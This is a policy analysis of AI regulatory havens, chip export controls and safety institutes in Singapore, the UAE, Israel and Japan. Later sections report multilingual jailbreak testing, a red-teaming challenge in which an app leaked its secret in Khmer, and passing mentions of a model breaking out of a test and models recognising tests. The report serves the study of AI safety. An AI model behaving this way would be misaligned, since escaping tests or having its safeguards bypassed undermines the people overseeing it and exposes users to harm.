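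Meta gave in and cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems from the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Earlier shareholders, including Tencent, then bought Manus back for $2 billion, and it began operating independently again under its founders on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026).

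Singapore's government did not resist when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. Chee Hong Tat, a cabinet minister, said in July that China had broken no Singaporean law. According to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Chee added that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore. This concession, from a country that profits from such moves, weakens the fear that a second mover will shelter any company that flees another state's rules.

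The reversal also affected other companies. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn't over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) cites a report that the Chinese AI companies Moonshot AI, StepFun and DeepRoute.ai were considering whether to dismantle their overseas holding structures. But some of the analysts Semafor interviewed blamed Manus's haste. Beijing had reportedly approved the move to Singapore, and intervened only when Manus sold itself to a large American company less than six months later. On this view, a slower and quieter move could still succeed.

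Manus could relocate within weeks, but its founders still had ties to China, and Meta still depended on advertising revenue from there. A government that regards AI talent as a strategic asset can do a lot to keep it, at least when the people or the buyer remain within its reach. The United States might do the same if a leading laboratory tried to move abroad to escape a safety law, although American courts would give the company more chances to object.

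Kam wants Southeast Asian governments to screen AI investments with a common checklist, partly to prevent a race to the bottom. The proposed questions cover ownership, chips, cloud services, data flows and cybersecurity, but not whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Adding a question about this would be easy and would make the checklist useful for frontier safety.

### Industry warnings and the reply

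AI companies often warn that strict rules will drive them or their industry abroad. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI still serves Europe.

Abiri collects several more of these warnings. OpenAI has warned American officials that regulatory arbitrage will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. It told a British consultation on copyright that companies choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. Tech Nation, which represents British start-ups, told parliament that 43% of founders in its survey were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. Other industry witnesses feared a "brain drain" to places such as the United States and Dubai.

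All of these groups would gain from lighter rules, and a founder who says in a survey that the company is "considering" a move has not committed to moving. But self-interested warnings can still be correct, so Abiri's reply needs evidence. The reply has four main parts.

Abiri first argues that the supposed havens do have rules. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This counters the view that China is lawless, but the argument is weak for the four second movers, because their rules for frontier developers are lighter than Europe's.

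Abiri then draws on Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to other problems. European capital markets are shallow and divided along national lines, bankruptcy law punishes failure, immigration rules keep out skilled workers, and labour laws make it hard for companies to change course. This is the most convincing part of the reply, because it explains why Europe lagged in technology long before the AI Act.

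Good rules can also speed up an industry. After the US Congress reformed drug approval in 1992, the median review time for new drugs eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Britain's financial regulator shortened the average wait for authorisation by 40% by letting companies try out products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Both improvements depended on a well-staffed regulator, though. The American reform made drug companies pay fees that funded more reviewers, while the EU has had only a few dozen people to evaluate frontier models.

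Finally, Abiri argues that investors prefer regulated markets, and cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth. The survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, where investors have good reason to fear fraud, so it is weak evidence about AI. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can do serious damage, as when American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs.

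Most of Abiri's evidence concerns whether rules slow innovation, and very little measures whether companies move. It shows that the industry exaggerates the danger of regulation, but not how much of that danger is real.

The UK government reports that around one in three AI start-ups surveyed in Britain were considering relocation. Over 25% gave better funding or a larger market as a reason, and over 10% gave regulation. If these percentages refer only to the start-ups considering a move, regulation was a reason for roughly one in thirty of all those surveyed. That figure covers every kind of regulation, and hardly any start-up would be big enough for a frontier law to apply to it.

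Smaller companies can still be sensitive to rules that don't affect leading developers. A small British firm that adapts an existing model with copyrighted material may find it hard to do that work in another country, whereas a large American developer already trains its models in the United States. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Can the UK become competitive on text and data mining for AI*, an advocacy paper, predicts that legal uncertainty will push AI companies out of Britain. This is more plausible for small firms than for leading developers, but small firms matter little to frontier safety.

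### Where researchers go and why

*Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the best survey of AI researchers' preferences, covered 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences. Professional opportunities were their most common reason for choosing a country, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate, and personal ties. Just under half considered immigration policy important. The most popular destinations were the United States, Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France, and none of the four second movers made the top five.

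The researchers answered before any country had a frontier AI law, so the survey can't show how much they would mind one. Scientists sometimes move for legal reasons, as a few stem-cell researchers did in the 2000s. But most AI researchers would hardly notice the European or Californian laws in their daily work, because those laws require tests, reports and security from developers and do not ban whole lines of research.

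Other things can matter much more than light rules. In Israel, permissive AI policy was not enough to offset reservist duty, missile attacks and political conflict. The policy stayed permissive throughout the war that began in October 2023, yet about 8,300 high-tech workers, or 2.1% of the high-tech workforce, left for long stays abroad between then and July 2024, according to the Israel Innovation Authority. Not all of them worked in AI, and some may since have returned. LinkedIn data published in Stanford HAI's 2025 index also showed Israel losing more AI workers than it gained in 2024.

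Israel still attracts people with roots there. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two partners in June 2024, opened with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Sutskever grew up partly in Jerusalem. The founders said they chose the two cities because they had deep roots there and could recruit top engineers. They did not mention regulation. A company that wanted to avoid rules would have had reason to avoid Palo Alto, since California's legislature was debating a strict frontier AI bill at the time.

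In the same LinkedIn data, the UAE was among the largest net gainers of AI workers relative to its size. Nearly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, and it has far too few citizens to staff a large AI industry, so it depends on recruiting from abroad. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, for example, recruited its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025 the university also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley to work on large general-purpose models, which suggests that light rules and high salaries were not enough to bring the best people to Abu Dhabi.

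LinkedIn's figures have serious limits because they include many people with AI skills who have never worked on a frontier model and miss people who don't use the site. Stanford HAI's totals for leading AI authors and inventors don't separate people who grew up in a country from those who arrived last year. The group that matters for frontier safety is much smaller, perhaps a few hundred people who know how to train the most capable models. National totals could stay flat even if several dozen of them moved.

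Such a move may require few people. Manus moved its technology to Singapore with a little over 40 engineers, and advertised there for AI engineers at $8,000 to $16,000 a month. A frontier team would cost far more, but a sovereign wealth fund could afford it. Giving the team enough computing power to make the move worthwhile would be harder. Of the four countries, the UAE is probably best placed to provide it, but it needs the US government's permission to import the chips.

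## Who controls the advanced chips these countries host?

The US government has the most control over these chips, at least until they are sold. American companies, above all Nvidia, design nearly all the advanced AI chips in data centres outside China, and American officials decide which foreign buyers can have them and on what terms. Those terms can place data centres under strict rules even in a country with no AI law. The UAE was the clearest example until July 2026, when the US government dropped the licence requirement for the largest Emirati buyer. Four months later it imposed a licence requirement on Singapore.

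### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to sell controlled goods to a foreign buyer. For AI chips, it comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The seller, which may be Nvidia or a company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, applies to BIS and names the buyer and the final users.
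2. BIS refuses, approves, or approves with conditions, such as guards at the site, checks on customers or regular reports.
3. The buyer accepts the conditions, because otherwise it gets no chips.
4. The controls stay with the chips after delivery. The buyer may need new permission to send them abroad or hand them to another company in the same country.

A January 2026 rule on sales to China shows what the conditions can look like. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS agreed to consider applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case if the seller could certify, among other things, that American customers had enough supply, that the buyer screened its own customers and limited remote access, and that a third party in the United States had tested the hardware. The rule does not require anyone to test the AI models that will run on the chips.

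BIS can punish an American seller directly, but it has much less power over the operator of a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Its main threat is to stop the next shipment, which works well only if the operator still wants more chips.

### How the UAE got its chips

G42 used to buy equipment from China's Huawei and own shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the US and China. A few months later it said it had sold its Chinese investments. Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, and Microsoft's president joined G42's board. G42 cut its Chinese ties, which no Emirati law required, because it wanted American chips and the US government would not have let it buy many while Huawei was a supplier.

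The two governments next agreed on a partnership during President Trump's visit in May 2025. Under the terms reported in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, and would invest as much in AI in the United States as it did at home. G42 would lead the construction of a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

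Chip exports under the partnership still needed licences, which came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and to Humain, its Saudi counterpart. The limit was almost certainly 35,000 for each company. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the chips as enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. At 35,000 chips per company, that is about 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, which is plausible. If the two companies had shared 35,000, it would be nearly 6 kilowatts, which is too high.

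G42 had wanted about 100,000 chips a year. The Commerce Department reportedly withheld approval until the UAE fulfilled its investment pledges, and then attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The first chips under the partnership reached the UAE in May 2026, a year after the two governments announced it.

### What G42's security scheme verifies

G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes the environment's main parts: locks and access controls, screening of staff, strict rules on who may use the machines, constant logging, and separation from G42's other systems. G42 developed it with the American and Emirati governments and follows US cybersecurity standards. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)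 reported that in March 2026 the US State Department described the environment as already operational and promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

G42 also announced a monitoring scheme, the Common Operating Picture, which would give outsiders a continuous view of the chips instead of an occasional audit. It is meant to answer three questions:

- Is each chip where G42 says it is?
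- Does G42 still have physical control of it?
- Is an authorised customer using it for an authorised purpose?

G42 wants to use cryptography to track how much computing each customer does, down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This would be more thorough than anything Japan or Singapore asks of its data centres. But in the March talks, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the scheme, and most public information about it comes from G42.

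If the scheme works as planned, it would quickly detect a missing rack of servers. A Chinese laboratory that rented chips through a front company would be harder to catch, because the company would look like an authorised customer unless somebody had checked who owned it.

### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, its most favoured group of export destinations, which includes Japan and many NATO members. The rule did not free every buyer in the UAE. As the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out, a company there still needs a licence for advanced chips unless it is on an approved list. The list has three parts:

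- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then they are supposed to have become American companies, and they must apply again if they have not. Other firms can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS will look at an applicant's ability to comply with export rules and its record of doing so, but the stated criteria do not include whether it develops AI carefully.

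Approved buyers no longer need individual licences, so the conditions attached to those licences don't apply to new shipments. G42 has a good reason to keep its security scheme running until at least April, but the July rule does not require it to.

BIS justified the change mainly by the UAE's value as an ally, citing the country's role in the war with Iran, its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and its own controls on sensitive trade. An American export control officer in the UAE checks on shipments with local authorities. BIS also expected about 50 fewer licence applications a year, although it put the saving in paperwork at only $950. The more serious practical argument is that if approvals take a year, a friendly government may start to look for a supplier that imposes fewer conditions. G42 has bought from Huawei before.

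A Just Security article argues against the rule, partly because the United States probably got little in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. American officials will know less about what happens in Emirati data centres and have less legal power to intervene, which could make it harder to protect model weights from theft. Saudi Arabia and Israel will probably ask for the same treatment. The article also notes that the UAE national security adviser has a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The stake is a reason to treat the official explanation with caution, though it doesn't prove that the investment led to the rule.

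G42's promise to become an American company is the best answer to these objections, because American regulators and courts have far more power over an American company than over a foreign one that has signed a list of conditions. Oddly, though, G42 got its approval before making the change, which it has until April to complete. For frontier safety, the rule's main drawback is that the US government gave up leverage it had never used for that purpose. It could have asked for safety tests as well as guards and logs, and it now has less to offer in exchange for such tests.

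### Data centres within missile range

A host country can also easily lose physical control of its chips, as Iran showed in 2026. Data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were among the first targets of Iranian drones and missiles after the war began in February. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March and that Iranian missiles had just hit the company's sites in Bahrain again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi.

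The attacks have weakened the UAE's main attraction, which is speed. An analysis in Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre there took about 22 months before the war, compared with two years in the United States. It assumes a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs outside the computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the investment. Under these fairly mild assumptions, building in the UAE becomes less profitable than building in the United States.

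Satellite pictures suggest that work on the Stargate campus has continued, but the war has probably slowed the build-up of chips in the Gulf more than any safety rule has. The war also adds a risk that licence conditions on theft and resale were never meant to cover. A laboratory that keeps its model weights in Abu Dhabi has to plan for an emergency evacuation of its staff.

### The servers that left Singapore

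Singapore has had a problem with chips being sent on to other countries. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's quarterly billings in late 2024, second only to the United States. Yet a minister told parliament in February 2025 that chips physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Most of the gap is legitimate, because international companies often pay through a Singapore office and have the goods sent elsewhere. But this practice also makes diverted shipments easier to hide.

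After an anonymous tip-off, Singapore's police investigated servers that had passed through local companies on their way to Malaysia and perhaps further. Prosecutors allege in their charges that, between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of the Aperia group told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user of the servers (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Police have seized about S$1 million and barred the sale of a house worth around S$55 million.

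In mid-November 2026 prosecutors widened the case by bringing 41 charges against a director of another company, one for each purchase of servers from Aperia by two firms linked to him. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that five people and six companies have been charged so far. The two firms bought 917 servers in total. If each held the usual eight chips, they would contain around 7,300 chips, about a fifth of the number the US government allowed G42 to buy in November 2025.

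Singapore is prosecuting alleged lies to a supplier as fraud, not as a breach of American export rules. A company that told its supplier the truth would not have committed this crime. Singapore is therefore a useful but limited partner, because its courts will punish people who abuse the country's reputation but don't enforce US chip policy as such.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, shows the difference. American officials began investigating it in 2024 over suspected diversion of chips to China. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in 2025, and that American and Singaporean officials inspected its site together. Singapore's police found no offence, but barred one of the company's former controllers from returning and kept the investigation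 open. In late November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong responded that Singapore would continue to investigate, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

For years, American rules allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. Engineers in Beijing could log in to chips in Osaka or Johor without any hardware crossing a border. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

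The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips at a data centre near Osaka run by a Japanese company, Datasection. Other Chinese companies may have bought chips outright through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to Quartz (2026), this became possible in May 2025, when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system introduced in the last days of the Biden administration. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security clarified that companies headquartered in China need a licence wherever they operate, but the same guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had (Holland & Knight, 2026).

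All this is a form of leakage, and it seems to have been large for some laboratories. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. That would make the race less close, though whether it would make AI safer is debatable.

BIS closed much of the gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Significant means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers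 it works with. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or perhaps 330 of the newer B200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's computing between them.

The Osaka arrangement would exceed the threshold dozens of times over. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". American power is limited here because the chips are already in Japan, and the clearest threat to their operator is that it won't get any more. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable. A Chinese company that rents less than the threshold from each of several unconnected operators may escape the rule, though it would struggle to train a frontier model that way.

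The November rule limits remote access to chips, which partly addresses one objection to the July rule. Contributors to Just Security had warned that licence-free chips would let Chinese companies use Emirati data centres remotely, because the limits on such use were in the licences. Under the July rule, however, approved buyers are still subject to BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and users, which now include the limit on remote access. G42 should therefore need a licence for new chips if it plans to rent a large number of them to a Chinese laboratory.

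### Israel, Japan and the price of being trusted

The rule of 19 November also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt. The four second movers now have quite different access:

| Country | Licence for advanced chips, December 2026 | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
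| Israel | Generally not needed | Chinese-owned buyers; large-scale rental to Chinese companies |
| Japan | Generally not needed | Chinese-owned buyers; large-scale rental to Chinese companies |
| Singapore | Needed | Buyers with American headquarters |
| UAE | Needed | Government agencies; G42 and Core42 until April 2027; eight American companies |

Israel's place in the table is less secure than Japan's. BIS lists Israel among countries of concern for missile technology, which would normally mean that AI chips need a licence, but Israel is exempt because it also belongs to Country Group A:6, a second tier of favoured destinations. The AI Diffusion Rule would have put Israel, Singapore and the UAE in a middle tier with limits on chip imports, while giving Japan almost free access. BIS formally repealed most of that rule in November. Just Security's contributors expect Israel to ask for the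 UAE's new status. That status would probably help Israel more with military goods than with AI chips, where its main obstacle is currently cost.

Access to chips doesn't guarantee access to models. An Israeli data centre full of Blackwells would not have restored access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable after the June order closed them to foreigners. Officials who worry about being cut off therefore have to consider American decisions about both chips and models.

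All four countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 with the United States and five other members of Pax Silica. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories will identify and protect sensitive technologies that a hostile state could steal or buy, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. They proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

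Israel's government presented the declaration as a step towards "Collaborative Sovereignty". Erez Askal, who runs the country's AI directorate, argues in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) that a state becomes technologically independent through alliances rather than in isolation. That is probably realistic for a country that can't make its own advanced chips.

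The declaration imposes few obligations. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), from the small specialist outlet Bureaucracy Times, notes that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out and pay for what they promised. Bean defends Pax Silica in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but acknowledges that critics had already called it non-binding and unfocused. Signing also did not protect Singapore from the licence requirement in the new rule that BIS announced the same day.

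The first working group, on "pro-innovation" policy, may matter most for frontier safety, and may harm it. The ten governments could use the group to encourage one another to keep their rules light. They could also use it to agree on common safety tests, but nothing in the published summary suggests that anyone has proposed this.

### How much of the world's AI compute is there?

The four countries' shares are small, though nobody outside the industry knows them precisely. The most useful public count is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. It found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of known AI supercomputers in March 2025 and China about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for all other countries, including those in Europe. The paper estimates that its data cover only 10–20% of the world total, so a single missed data centre could change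 a small country's share severalfold.

More recent figures for the individual countries measure different things, and they don't add up to a ranking:

- **UAE:** The first 250 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus were due to start operating in 2026. At 3 kilowatts per chip, that is room for something like 80,000 Blackwells. The full 5 gigawatts would hold over 1.5 million.
- **Japan:** The Osaka site alone has about 15,000 Blackwells, mostly for a Chinese customer.
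- **Israel:** The civilian national supercomputer had about 4,000 processors in August 2026, not counting private and military machines.
- **Singapore:** Its share of Nvidia's physical deliveries was below 1% in early 2025.

Of these countries, only the UAE has plans that would make it one of the world's leading hosts of advanced chips, and American companies will run much of the equipment there. A country's share of the world's chips therefore overstates what its own government or companies could do with them.

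### Secure chips and unsafe models

Suppose a company on G42's approved list trains a model in Abu Dhabi that turns out to be very good at designing viruses. All of G42's checks still pass, because every chip is in its proper place, the guards have checked everyone's badge, the customer is American, and the logs are complete. All this can happen without anyone breaking an export rule or being required to find out what the model can do.

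American chip controls are meant to stop theft, smuggling and use by China. The BIS announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The controls deal with who uses a chip and where, while a frontier safety law deals with what a model can do and what its developer has done about it. G42 has a voluntary safety framework, but it is separate from the export rules.

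Security measures such as locks, staff checks and access logs reduce a real frontier risk, because a criminal group that steals the weights of a dangerous model can remove its safeguards. Good isolation might also make it harder for a model to break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in the summer. But the US government now tracks the chips bound for Abu Dhabi more closely than the models that will run on them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export control for the weights of the most advanced models, but BIS removed that control in November with the rest of the rule.

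Adding safety requirements to the existing system would not be very hard. If G42's monitoring works, it will record which customer used how many chips and for how long, which is most of what an official needs to estimate a training run's total compute. The operator could then report any customer that exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the US government could make chip supplies conditional on independent tests of the resulting model. The UAE has accepted strict American conditions on a technology before, in its nuclear agreement. The bigger obstacle is that Washington would be asking a foreign company for tests that no federal law requires of American ones. BIS could conveniently raise the matter before G42's approval runs out on 6 April 2027.

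## Do these countries spread safety practices?

The American conditions on G42's chips cover guards and access logs but not tests of dangerous models. Singapore and Japan do test models, and their governments present these tests and the agreements they help broker as a contribution to everyone's safety.

Producing safety knowledge, getting developers to adopt it and signing statements about it are different things. If testers in Singapore find that a chatbot's safeguards fail in Khmer, they have produced knowledge, but nobody is safer until the developer fixes the safeguards. A declaration that safeguards should work in every language is useful only if it makes that fix more likely.

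### Two small institutes

Singapore and Japan each have an AI safety institute. Singapore's is a partnership between IMDA, the digital regulator, and the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the centre has a $50 million grant (presumably Singapore dollars) that began in October 2022. The grant predates the institute and also pays for other work, such as training 100 researchers in digital trust, so the institute's share must be smaller. Even the whole grant is worth less than half the roughly £66 million that Britain's AI Security Institute receives in a year.

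Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology. It had about 30 staff in late 2025, when the government set a long-term goal of about 200, close to the size of Britain's institute.

Both institutes were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, together with those of the United States, Britain, the EU and five other countries. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Israel and the UAE were not among the ten founders.

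### Testing safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's small institute led the network's multilingual test, working with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages.

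The testers started with 699 English prompts on five subjects: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. They translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, producing over 6,000 new prompts. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model then classified each answer as acceptable or not, and people who knew the language checked the classifications.

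Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. The gap also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training data. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The automated judge was a useful first filter but missed subtle cases, so a developer that relies on one to test its product in Telugu may overestimate the product's safety.

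Vij and colleagues acknowledge that these results are only indicative. There was only one run per language, most languages had few human reviewers, and some translated prompts still contained English names. Neither model was close to the frontier when the paper came out in January 2026. The prompts also did not focus on biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so the exercise tested whether safeguards carry over between languages, not whether a model has dangerous abilities.

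The exercise put little pressure on the two developers because the institutes chose not to reveal which model was which. More than 80% of one model's answers were acceptable, and more than 60% of the other's. A company choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 for a Malay chatbot can't use the result, and the developer with the weaker model faces no embarrassment. Anonymity may have made it easier to agree on the exercise, although the testers did not need the developers' permission because both models were free to download.

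*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the exercise for another reason, classing Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration" because Kenyan experts marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The paper accepts that the methods were rigorous. Its criticism matters for spreading safety practices because a country that only marks answers doesn't learn to run a test by itself. Japan and Australia came closer to learning this, since both ran the prompts independently in one language.

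### Agents, and the missing tests before release

A later joint exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity part is closer to frontier safety, and it went to the institute with more money and better access to developers.

Singapore's institute has also worked with individual partners, translating local safety tests with Japan's institute and examining automated judges with Canada's. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* page summarises a study, conducted with South Korea's institute, of agents performing 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. The agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled sensitive data. A company that checks only whether an agent completed its task, such as issuing a refund, would miss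 this. Testers of more dangerous systems could make the same mistake if they check an agent's results but not how it got them.

Japan's institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute in October 2025. But British and American government testers examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release as early as 2024, and no comparable test by the Japanese or Singaporean institute appears to be public. In its July 2026 plan, Japan promised to evaluate frontier models before they threaten national security, which suggests that officials see this as a gap.

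Testing a model before release is more useful because the developer can still change or withhold it. Such testing requires the developer's consent or a law. Japan's planned bill would give the institute a larger role and may give the government more leverage, but Singapore has no such bill.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

IMDA has organised two public red-teaming events. In late 2024, over 350 people in nine countries tested four language models for biased stereotypes, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists the models as Aya, Claude, Llama and Singapore's SEA-LION, but counts only about 50 participants, probably those who attended in person.

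At the second event, in January 2026, over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract secrets from simulated apps in seven challenges, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The partners included Japan's institute and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.

One participant attacked the same app in English and Khmer. Getting the secret took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, but in Khmer the app revealed it as soon as the participant asked whether it knew any special words. One person's results on one app are very weak evidence of the gap's size, but the multilingual test, which used thousands of prompts, found a gap in the same direction.

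Real products have similar problems. An IMDA official told GovInsider about a Thai bank that submitted its staff-benefits chatbot to a Singaporean testing programme, expecting a routine check (GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026)). When testers asked the chatbot in Thai about the stock exchange, it named particular shares in a way that staff could take as investment advice. The bank learned something it could act on, although the harm at stake was bad financial advice.

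None of these leaks would be a disaster, but the weakness behind them matters for frontier safety because a criminal who wants help with a virus can write in any language or machine-translate the request. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by trying several languages with little training data. Since others had already discovered the weakness, Singapore deserves credit mainly for adding a common method, native speakers to check the answers, and evidence from more languages.

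### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore's government invited AI experts to agree on what safety researchers should study. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), combined earlier research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's institute, and went through several rounds of comments from participants. IMDA officials write in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that over 100 experts from 11 countries took part. They agreed on three areas of work:

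- **Risk assessment:** measuring what a system can do and how much harm it could cause, including through outside audits
- **Development:** specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and checking the result
- **Control:** monitoring a system in use and being able to intervene

A second meeting in May 2026 produced a longer edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), with over 100 contributors from 13 countries. The steering committee included Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from Chinese institutions. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed, as did researchers from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. G42 and Japan's institute each had a contributor, but no Israeli organisation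 is listed among the affiliations.

The new edition treats societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Examples include patching critical software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. The contributors also wanted more work on two problems that have become urgent. Models with public weights, whose safeguards users can remove, are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Oversight is also getting harder, because some models recognise tests and developers increasingly use AI to supervise other AI. The contributors called for tests that still work under those conditions, secure access for outside testers, and clear red lines on abilities that could undermine human control.

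These priorities are much closer to frontier safety than Singapore's own tests. They are also fairly easy to agree on. The contributors wrote that sharing such research has "little to no competitive cost", and nobody had to promise to slow down, publish test results or spend money. The companies' researchers took part as experts, so their participation doesn't bind their employers.

A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including that each agent should have as few permissions as possible, have a traceable identity and be interruptible. Several closely resemble the guidance on agents that Singapore had issued in January. The meeting therefore let Singapore present its approach to the world's main developers, which is probably as much influence as a country of its size can expect without a law.

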